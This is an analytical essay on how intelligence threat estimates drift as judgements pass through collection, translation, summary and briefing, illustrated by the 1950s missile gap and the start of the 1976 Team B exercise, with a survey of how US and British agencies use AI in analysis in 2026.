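# How Threat Estimates Drift: Four Intelligence Failures and What They Suggest About AI in Intelligence Analysis

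## How threat estimates are made and where AI now takes part

A threat estimate is an analyst's written judgement, based on incomplete evidence, of what an adversary has, can do or intends. Intelligence services write them for presidents, ministers and military commanders, who use them to decide what weapons to buy, where to station forces and how to respond to a rival's moves. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes this arrangement as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to recruit someone who attends the deliberations and to photograph the missiles from orbit.

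People who rely on others to observe for them in this way are badly placed to check the result. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board behind the main US estimates from 1952 to 1967, explained why by imagining an officer briefing on a newly photographed airfield. The officer can give the runway's length as fact, because the camera recorded it. The officer is making a judgement in calling the airfield military, though the parked aircraft and layout make this perhaps 90 percent certain. It may be that no one knows whether the other country will extend the runway for its bombers, since its leaders may not have decided. Kent argued that the passages readers care about most contain far more judgement than fact, because governments guard most closely what outsiders most want to know.

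Ground truth, meaning later or independent evidence that shows whether an estimate was right, can take years to arrive. Nobody can score a forecast of a rival's missile force five years from now until that time has passed and someone has counted the missiles. Sometimes ground truth never arrives. If leaders respond to an estimate by arming, the rival may change its plans, and no one can know what it would have done otherwise.

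### From a source to a briefing

An estimate begins with reports, and many people handle a report before a leader hears of it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) divides the British process into tasking, collection, analysis and dissemination, which all go on at once. This section divides the work more finely, into collecting, sorting, translating, summarising, judging, drafting, reviewing and briefing, because wording tends to change when one person hands over to the next. An invented report can pass through these stages.

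A railway clerk in a rival state meets his case officer, the intelligence officer who recruited him. The clerk says a colleague in the dispatch office told him that a depot near the northern border may be getting eight missile transporters before winter. He has seen no paperwork. The case officer records this in the clerk's own words and adds what the service knows about the clerk's access, record and reasons for talking. At headquarters, a reports officer sorts several hundred messages that morning and chooses which ones the missile analysts will see. The reports officer sends them this one. If it had been archived instead, nothing the analysts later wrote would have shown that it was missing.

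The clerk's verb can mean "may be getting" or "is due to get", and the translator reasonably picks the second. Somebody then summarises the page in one line for a daily digest, saying that the northern depot is due to receive eight missile transporters by winter. The line doesn't mention the colleague, so readers can't tell that the report is hearsay.

Now an analyst has to judge what it means. She compares the line with satellite images of a longer railway siding at the depot. The transporters could be additional ones or replacements for a worn-out set, or the rival's security service could have planted the story. She thinks expansion is the best explanation, though not by much, and drafts a sentence saying the rival is "likely" enlarging its missile force in the north. Other agencies review the draft, and one that prefers the replacement theory says so in a footnote. A week later a briefer,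 who has ten minutes to cover nine subjects with the head of government, says only that the rival is moving more missiles north.

A clerk reported what a colleague thought might happen, and the head of government now takes it as fact. Nobody here lied, and it would be harsh to call anyone careless.

### National estimates, hedges and footnotes

Agencies have built defences against this sort of loss, most visibly in the United States. The most formal US product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgement on one question. For urgent questions they write a shorter Special NIE. In Kent's day, a central office drafted the text from the agencies' written contributions. About twenty experts worked on the draft, Kent's board brought it close to final form, and the heads of the agencies made the last revisions and approved it.

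When rival agencies must agree on one text, the wording tends to become vague. An agency that cannot accept the wording can add a dissent footnote to the estimate to record that it disagrees and why. The footnote preserves the minority view for readers who look for it. It helps less when a reader sees only a summary or when a briefer short of time leaves it out.

The other defence is the hedge, a word or phrase that states how uncertain a judgement is. Kent learned how badly hedges can fail from NIE 29-51 of March 1951, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. The agreed text described an attack as a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the man, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.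 Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had spent weeks agreeing on the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent's remedy was a short list of expressions tied to rough odds, but he never got the agencies to adopt it. Some colleagues laughed. Others, whom he nicknamed the "poets", thought numbers gave a false precision to speculation about human affairs. He conceded that they had a point, because many readers are poets too and will miss the precise meaning however carefully the writer encodes it. Rank was also an obstacle, and Kent asked who was going to tell a director of central intelligence that the revision he had just scribbled broke the vocabulary rules.

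Half a century later the idea became a rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for all US intelligence agencies in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts who express likelihood must use the directive's terms.

| ICD 203 term (and permitted synonym) | ICD 203 range | Nearest term in Kent's chart | Kent's odds |
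|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% | almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |
| very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% | none | |
| unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% | probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% | chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
| likely (probable) | 55–80% | probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% | none | |
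| almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% | almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 |

The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in that judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can judge an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgment, and must state the two in separate sentences. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, attributes years of inconsistent practice to the directive's failure to define confidence levels, and the 2015 text still does not define "high confidence".

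Other provisions apply directly to the railway clerk's case. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including access, motive and possible deception. They must separate what a source reported from what they assume and what they conclude. When their argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must also weigh alternative explanations and tell the reader when agencies differ significantly. An analyst who followed these rules would have noticed the missing colleague, provided that she worked from the original report rather than the digest.

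### What drift is

Drift is a gradual change in an estimate, or in the confidence attached to it, that new evidence does not justify. A judgement that moves from "unlikely" to "likely" because a satellite photographed the missiles has not drifted. Estimates can drift towards complacency as well as towards alarm.

Drift takes more than one pass through the pipeline, even if that pass loses information. Suppose last year's estimate said the northern force was likely growing, and this year's analyst takes that as the starting point for judging why. This is layering, which means building a new judgement on earlier ones without carrying their uncertainty forward. After a few rounds, analysts can end up treating hearsay as background knowledge.

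Drift is easy to confuse with three other kinds of failure. The first is a single mistake, such as an analyst taking a grain silo for a missile silo. It can be traced to a person and a date and corrected with a better photograph, though it may start a drift if others build on it before then. The second is a missed surprise attack, which is a failure to warn of one event. Drift can contribute to that failure, but a service may also miss an attack when its estimates haven't changed at all. The third is lying, which requires someone who knows or believes one thing and writes another. Drift can happen without any such person, which is part of why inquiries that look for a culprit have trouble with it. In real cases the distinction between drift and lying is less clear, since officials can put pressure on analysts without asking anyone to falsify anything.

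The best-documented episodes are the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles; the 1976 Team B exercise, in which outside reviewers rewrote the CIA's view of Soviet aims; the Soviet RYAN program, which watched for signs of a Western nuclear attack; and the estimates of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

In principle, testing for drift is a simple matter of comparing successive estimates and checking what evidence arrived between them. ICD 203 comes close to requiring this, since analysts must state how a major judgement compares with earlier published analysis and what new information or reasoning lies behind a change. But the directive expresses likelihood in words that each cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the analysts' real belief about the northern force rises by three percentage points with each edition, from 57 percent to 78 percent over eight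 editions. All eight would correctly use the word "likely", so no analyst would have a change to explain.

### What AI does at each step in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about AI in intelligence work comes from the trade press and from speeches by officials, who have an incentive to sound up to date. In speeches, officials can also easily blur what a system does now with what it will do later. The ambition is public. In a request for records from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) quoted the goal of "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle" and said that the public knows little about the results.

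AI already affects how case officers collect intelligence, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article the CIA published. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, expects AI to improve the monitoring of adversaries, but his remarks, as the NRO (2026) summarised them, were mostly about the future.

Sorting is much further along. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, models now do large portions of the imagery work, detecting objects and flagging anomalies, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The article also notes that the algorithms interpret context less well than human analysts do. In the invented case, software might well have spotted the longer siding, but a person would still have had to work out what it was for. The NSA plans to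 go further with its own material. In September, its cybersecurity chief expected tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Machine translation is established practice. By October 2024 the CIA was using AI to translate, transcribe and triage content, and the Aspen Institute (2024) cited the agency's OSIRIS platform as the most vivid example of AI helping analysts get through large volumes of material. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft, are now available to anyone in the US military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose service, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026). That figure covers the whole department and doesn't show how many users write intelligence or what they do with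 the output.

Judging is the step that officials most firmly reserve for people, but AI has played some part in it. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power had used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty, for a US government client. A single success is hard to evaluate without knowing how often the system predicted invasions that did not happen.

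The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave the clearest statement about AI in drafting and reviewing in a speech on 9 April 2026. He said the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also announced plans, reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software. These will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, which are rules for sound analysis such as those in ICD 203. They will also help with triage and flag trends. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) noted that humans would stay in the process. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission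 partner".

The promise about thinking is hard to reconcile with the promise about key judgments, the few sentences at the top of an estimate that busy readers actually read. Choosing between "may" and "likely" in those sentences is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who edits a machine's first draft can change the word only if she notices it, and *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article from the CIA, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

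It is unclear how big a step the first AI-generated report was. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, described it as fully autonomous. Defense One's wording is more modest. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gave the report's subject or its readers, and a machine-written digest of foreign newspapers would be a much smaller step than a machine-written judgement about a missile force. The outlets also give different timetables for the AI coworkers. Semafor says they will be in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, while Defense One says they will arrive in "coming years".

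Buying the software has become much quicker. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (June 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that acquiring a new technology used to take up to 24 months, and clearing a security assessment took at least nine more. He said the agency now aims to finish most acquisitions within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He promised to take "smart risks" and make corrections along the way, and insisted that only people can decide which path to follow.

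Every agency gives a similar assurance that people will check the work. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to all models and does not expect them to replace analysts. In remarks quoted by ExecutiveGov, he said that a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, so that the agency stays within the law. But a summary can drop the word "may" without breaking any law, so a check for legality could miss the error. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* reports that buyouts and early retirements have also reduced the number of experienced US analysts, who might have caught it.

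Outside the United States, the fullest public account is British. Semafor notes that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024. In their foreword to the study by Hughes and colleagues, the heads of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that AI was not new to their organisations. The study, commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, also provides the best evidence on the last step, briefing. Over seven months, the researchers interviewed officials, ran focus groups and put senior decision-makers through a simulated crisis. The decision-makers trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why, and they trusted it more when a source that did not involve AI agreed. These instincts are sensible, but readers can act on them only if an assessment discloses that AI was used. In 2024 Britain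 had no settled threshold for disclosure, and Hughes and colleagues recommended that the government write one. They also argued that an analyst who declines to use AI may breach the duty to cover all the relevant material. Far less is public about Russian or Chinese practice, so what is publicly known about AI in intelligence analysis currently comes mostly from the United States and Britain.

### Why this reaches nuclear weapons

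Governments discussing AI and nuclear weapons focus mainly on who may launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a rule that keeps software away from the launch order is comparatively easy to write. But threat estimates affect decisions long before anyone considers a launch. A new missile takes years to develop, so planners size an arsenal against what they think the rival will have by the time it is ready. The number of bombers or submarines a state keeps ready to fire depends on how likely its leaders think a surprise attack is. In a crisis, the same troop movement can look like an exercise or like preparation for war, and how leaders interpret it depends a good deal on the estimates they have been reading for the past five years.

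Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he considered indirect use all but certain, through sensors, intelligence systems and language models that staff use for work not labeled as nuclear. Their output can enter broader assessments and then nuclear planning, sometimes without any mention of a model, so decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events.

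Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since, and his complaint about brittleness is now the most outdated of the three. His practical requests do not depend on that complaint. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning, and he wants studies of its indirect effects to begin now, because there may be no time to ask in a real crisis.

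## How assumptions about Soviet factories produced the missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, much of the American public, Congress and military believed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). This supposed lead was called the missile gap. An ICBM could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to an American city, and nobody had a defence against one. American intelligence agencies forecast at various times that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by 1961. In the middle of that year it had four launchers, according to a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

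The analysts could see almost nothing of Soviet missile bases, so they worked from assumptions about Soviet industry. This approach had already failed with bombers. In July 1955 American air attachés watched 28 Bison bombers fly over Moscow, and Air Force Intelligence guessed that about twice as many existed. According to Kaplan, the Air Force analysts then worked out the floor space of the Moscow bomber plant from captured German reconnaissance photographs. They assumed two shifts of workers and a "learning curve", the rate at which a factory speeds up with practice. They added a second plant that nobody had seen and projected roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s. That was also about the number they thought the Soviets would need to attack the United States, so nobody had much reason to question it.

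Economists at the CIA, led by Edward Proctor, found the Air Force's error by studying the bombers' tail numbers, which ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. By late 1957 the agencies had dropped the big bomber forecast, but they kept their belief about what the Soviets wanted. Kaplan argues that Air Force Intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

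### How a worked example became a forecast

In March 1957 the agencies estimated in CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) that Soviet industry could mass-produce whatever missiles it developed, but that a shortage of electronics would seriously restrict output until about 1958. In August the Soviets announced a successful ICBM test, and in October and November they put two Sputnik satellites into orbit. By 11 December the agencies had moved their estimated date for the first operational Soviet ICBMs from 1960–1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to a briefing paper, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They had detected four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, two of which carried the satellites.

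The special estimate behind that briefing was CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), or SNIE 11-10-57. The analysts admitted that they did not know which Soviet plants were working on ICBMs and had no direct evidence of preparations to build them in quantity, so they asked whether the Soviet economy could support a large program. They picked a force of 500 missiles, wrote that the figure was arbitrary, and estimated its cost. Output would rise from six or seven missiles a month to about 40 within 10 to 14 months. The missiles could be carried on 50 trains of more than 100 cars each, for about $2.5 billion, or placed in hardened underground sites, for $3.5 billion. About 28,000 men would crew the launchers and control sites. The analysts concluded that such a program was well within Soviet means.

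This was reasonable as an exercise in economics, and the analysts stated in the discussion that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build 500 missiles. The problem was the conclusions at the front, where they wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, which they defined in a footnote as 500 missiles. Three paragraphs later they wrote that the Soviets could have 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. A reader who put these statements together had a forecast of 500 missiles by mid-1962 at the latest and perhaps by mid-1960. The agencies also circulated the conclusions without the discussion, so that version omitted the analysts' statement that they had no evidence of such a plan.

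Army and Joint Staff intelligence both dissented from parts of this estimate, but neither objected to the figure of 500. The Army expected the first missiles to have a shorter range. The Joint Staff's representative thought the August and September launches were rehearsals for the satellite launches, so ICBM testing had not yet begun.

In August 1958 the agencies repeated the calculation in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (NIE 11-5-58), with somewhat later dates. They judged that the Soviets could have ten missiles during 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. This time the analysts warned explicitly in a footnote that the numbers were arbitrary and were not "an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

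In December 1957 the analysts wrote that the Soviets could build 500 missiles, but people, eventually including people at the CIA, took the figure as a forecast. A 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, listed it as the greatest overestimate of the period. The review survives in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Taken literally, the figure may not have been an overestimate, because the Soviets could have had the capacity to build 500 missiles without using it.

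### Changing the yardstick

A crash program needs many flight tests, and the Soviets were flying too few. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had a panel of outside missile experts who expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959. When they met that August, they counted 25 and described the pace as deliberate. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted in February that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter record that Proctor and his CIA colleague Roland Inlow accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

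In CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), or NIE 11-8-59, the agencies forecast for the first time how many ICBMs the Soviets would probably have. The forecast covered both missiles ready to fire on launchers and missiles in stock. The agencies still had no deployed missiles to count. According to Parkinson and Potter, they based the low end of the forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on that of two. They also calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would want for destroying American bomber bases and missile sites. They ruled out a crash program and settled on 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief agreed with that range but forecast far more for later years, because he believed the Soviets were after "decisive military superiority".

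This was a better way to make an estimate, but Congress disliked it. In January 1960 the new secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no missile gap, because the agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. His predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one lead. A week after Gates spoke, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles repeatedly explained that the new figures were based on better evidence, but the senators remained sceptical. For two years officials had let a capability figure pass as a forecast, so when they made a real forecast, they seemed to be redefining the threat to make it look smaller.

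### Ninety-five places to look

Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a fresh look at the evidence. The Air Force kept a closely held list of suspected ICBM sites, and the interagency missile committee had to ask for a written copy of the briefing based on it. A working group then reviewed about 95 locations and reported in April 1960. It confirmed one site, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed no sites as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

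In the National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), an agency analyst wrote that the chairman then briefed Dulles on the finding, which contradicted the estimate the agencies had issued in February. In response, a permanent group was set up to review every suspected site again, led by an Air Force major and including the analyst.

Inlow, meanwhile, worked backwards from the size of a missile force to what it would require. He estimated that 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous manufacturing plants, and activity on that scale ought to leave traces. The analysts could explain why they had found no launch sites, since U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, but they had no such explanation for the lack of signs of construction.

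In May the Soviets shot down a U-2, and the flights over their territory ended. The agencies issued their next estimate, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (NIE 11-8-60), in August without new photographs. They wrote that they could not positively identify a single operational launching site outside the test range, then sketched three "illustrative" Soviet programs, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. Most agencies picked one of the three. Army intelligence objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

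The majority was right that searching part of a very large country can't show that the rest is empty, but finding no launch complexes was still evidence that there were few. Suppose the Soviets had scattered ten complexes at random, and analysts could spot any in the third of the country that the search covered. The chance of finding none would be under 2 percent. The actual search was patchier and the photographs were harder to read, so the real chance would have been higher. Even so, repeatedly finding nothing should have lowered the forecast a good deal, but the CIA's figure for mid-1961 hardly moved.

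### What the satellites settled

Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite program, returned its first film of the Soviet Union in August 1960. That one mission produced more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights together, but the argument continued. The agencies wrote in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61, June 1961) that the lack of evidence could mean either good Soviet security or few missiles, and that they could not be sure which. They still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers, based mainly on a "sense of the tempo" of the program and a judgement about how much they had probably missed. They also noted that a single large plant could have built 200 to 300 missiles by then. A few weeks earlier, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

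Photographs from that June and July finally let the analysts identify ICBM complexes with confidence. The sites looked much like installations at the test range, so the analysts knew what to search for and could establish that many of the suspected areas contained no such complexes. In September, CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), or NIE 11-8/1-61, announced a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers. This removed most of the force that the analysts had described fifteen weeks earlier, in June.

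The analysts could now also explain why there were so few missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but enormous, and its crews could not keep it fuelled for long. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model, a decision that nobody could have worked out from a factory's floor space.

| Estimate | Issued | Forecast for | ICBMs forecast | Dissents | Launchers actually deployed |
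|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 | December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 missiles possible | none on this figure | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| NIE 11-5-58 | 19 August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 missiles possible | none on this figure | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| NIE 11-8-59 | 9 February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers | within the range: Air Force 185; Army and Navy about 140 | 4 |
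| | | mid-1963 | 350–450 launchers | Air Force 640 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-60 | 1 August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 launchers (CIA) | Air Force 200; Army and Navy 50 | 4 |
| | | mid-1963 | 400 launchers (CIA) | Air Force 700; Army and Navy 200 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-61 | 7 June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers | Air Force at least 120; State 75–125; Army and Navy "a few" | 4 |
| | | mid-1963 | 150–300 launchers | Air Force 550; State 200–450; Army and Navy 100–200 | 91 |
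| NIE 11-8/1-61 | 21 September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Air Force about 50 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| | | mid-1963 | 75–125 launchers | Air Force about 250 | 91 |

The mid-1961 figures for NIE 11-8-60 come from a later CIA briefing paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The two earliest rows count missiles and the others count launchers, which makes the fall look steeper than it was. In the 1957 exercise, the analysts assumed only 250 launchers for their 500 missiles. Counted in missiles, the forecast for mid-1961 fell from as many as 500 to between 175 and 270 by February 1960. The last forecast in the table was about right, though later American forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low.

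### Why alarm grew while the forecasts fell

The official forecasts for 1961 fell from one estimate to the next, while the public grew more alarmed and John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The drift was in how people used the figure of 500, which analysts had introduced as an arbitrary number for testing what the Soviet economy could bear. Within a year or two, people were planning around it, although no new evidence supported it.

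Part of the explanation is that many of the most worried people never saw the lower estimates. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending national estimates to contractors, including RAND, the research institute that advised the Air Force. RAND's strategists got their figures from the Air Force, whose estimates stayed high. According to Kaplan, they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles and thought these numbers were generously low, unaware that some agencies were predicting 50. In the Senate, Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, was also hearing mainly the Air Force's estimates.

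One of Symington's informants was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM and stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. In the summer of 1958, Lanphier and Symington told Dulles that CIA staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. Dulles replied that there had been only six. Lanphier reasoned correctly that a country that had flown six tests could not be about to field 100 missiles, so either the test count or the official estimate had to be wrong. He concluded that the test count was wrong, but the error was in the estimate.

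The comparison that gave the missile gap its name would have misled even someone who read the estimates accurately. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* defines the gap as a comparison between American ICBM strength "as then programmed" and estimates of future Soviet strength. The American figure came from a schedule that called for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961, while the Soviet figure, at least in the early estimates, was closer to the most the Soviet economy could produce. Nobody was asking how many missiles American industry could have built with the effort the Soviets were supposedly making. The United States deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was ahead by 1961, and probably from the start.

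Service interests explain why the agencies disagreed, but the shared assumption that the Soviets would build what they could seems a better explanation of why every agency's forecast was far too high. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, and the Air Force's forecasts for later years were consistently the highest. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a small Soviet force suited them, and Kaplan says this was one reason that other agencies didn't take their low numbers seriously. Yet their August 1960 forecast of 50 launchers for mid-1961, the most accurate of the agencies' forecasts, was still more than ten times too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast of 150 was nearly forty times too high.

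### The same reports in London

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the British government's agreed estimates, worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately. The two groups of analysts differed mainly in their assumptions. In April 1960 the committee's agenda included an item headed "American Suspicions of the British Approach to the East-West Conflict".

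For most of the period, the British did poorly at estimating medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kind that could reach Britain. The Americans did well on medium-range missiles, at least by 1961, when new evidence confirmed their June figure of 250 to 300 launchers. General skill can't account for this mixed record, which makes the comparison more useful and suggests that the differences came from what analysts assumed about each weapon. The comparison is still loose, because the two countries traded judgements as well as reports, and Britain was not sizing an ICBM force of its own against the Soviet one.

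### Did the estimates cause the crisis?

In his 1968 paper, Stoertz argued that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He blamed the way Soviet tests and satellites had impressed everyone, and the public habit of comparing Soviet capabilities with American plans. He pointed out that the agencies made no such comparisons and did not publish their estimates.

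The timing supports him. If the estimates had been driving the alarm, it should have eased in 1960, when the estimates came down. Sputnik also frightened millions of people who had never heard of a National Intelligence Estimate.

His claim that the agencies made no comparisons is weaker. In NIE 11-8-60 they worked out when each of the two larger illustrative programs would let the Soviets severely damage most of the American bomber bases. Stoertz himself wrote that they had expected mid-1961 to be the Soviets' greatest opportunity to gain an advantage over the United States, which is effectively a comparison. The estimates were secret, but their numbers did not stay secret, and he conceded that both defenders and critics of the administration had used the estimates' conclusions in public. Sputnik could frighten people without any help from analysts, but it gave them no figure for how many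 missiles to expect, or when.

Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimates, knew there was little evidence for the numbers. In a briefing note he dictated in February 1961, unpublished at the time, he called the evidence on Soviet production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He said he would have preferred to give no numbers, but the ICBM was too important for the agencies to have that option. Stoertz's verdict is fair for 1960, when critics were quoting figures that the CIA had already lowered, but too lenient on the estimates of 1957 and 1958, which were the source of the 500 figure. The NSA analyst who had searched for the missing sites similarly thought that Kennedy had merely been repeating the intelligence estimates as they stood.

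## How the choice of reviewers shaped the Team B exercise

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, read the secret intelligence behind its main annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival account. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Working from largely the same evidence, the agencies' own analysts had judged for years that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to deter one. Team B wrote its report in about twelve weeks, whereas the missile gap took years to develop.

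### Forecasts that were too low

After overestimating the Soviet ICBM force during the missile gap, American analysts began to underestimate it. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares their forecasts with the number of ICBMs the Soviets later deployed.

| Estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Launchers deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-63 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
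| NIE 11-8-64 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| NIE 11-8-65 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| NIE 11-8-66 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The analysts reasoned that a few hundred well-protected missiles would deter an American attack, and that Soviet leaders would want little more than that. Garthoff, who had worked on CIA estimates, finds this reasoning hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was deploying more than 1,000 missiles.

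By the mid-1970s the critics had a good deal of evidence. In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter published the record of low forecasts. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent.

### Choosing the readers and the question

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and former officials who reviewed intelligence for the White House. Its members believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford, in which outsiders would see whether the agencies' data could support different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, delayed the exercise by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate already under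 way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

The CIA set up three panels, on missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. The third became famous and is usually what people mean by "Team B". Its leader was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow through trade and arms control. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalled taking two Air Force generals, John Vogt and Jasper Welch, from the CIA's list of candidates and adding seven people of his own. They included Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Paul Nitze,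 a former deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official. The Senate committee wrote that the advisory board took an active part in choosing members. Pipes insisted that he had chosen them himself, with Bush's approval, and had never met anyone on the board before he joined.

Team B's members acknowledged in the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, an approving reprint of extracts, cuts that sentence.

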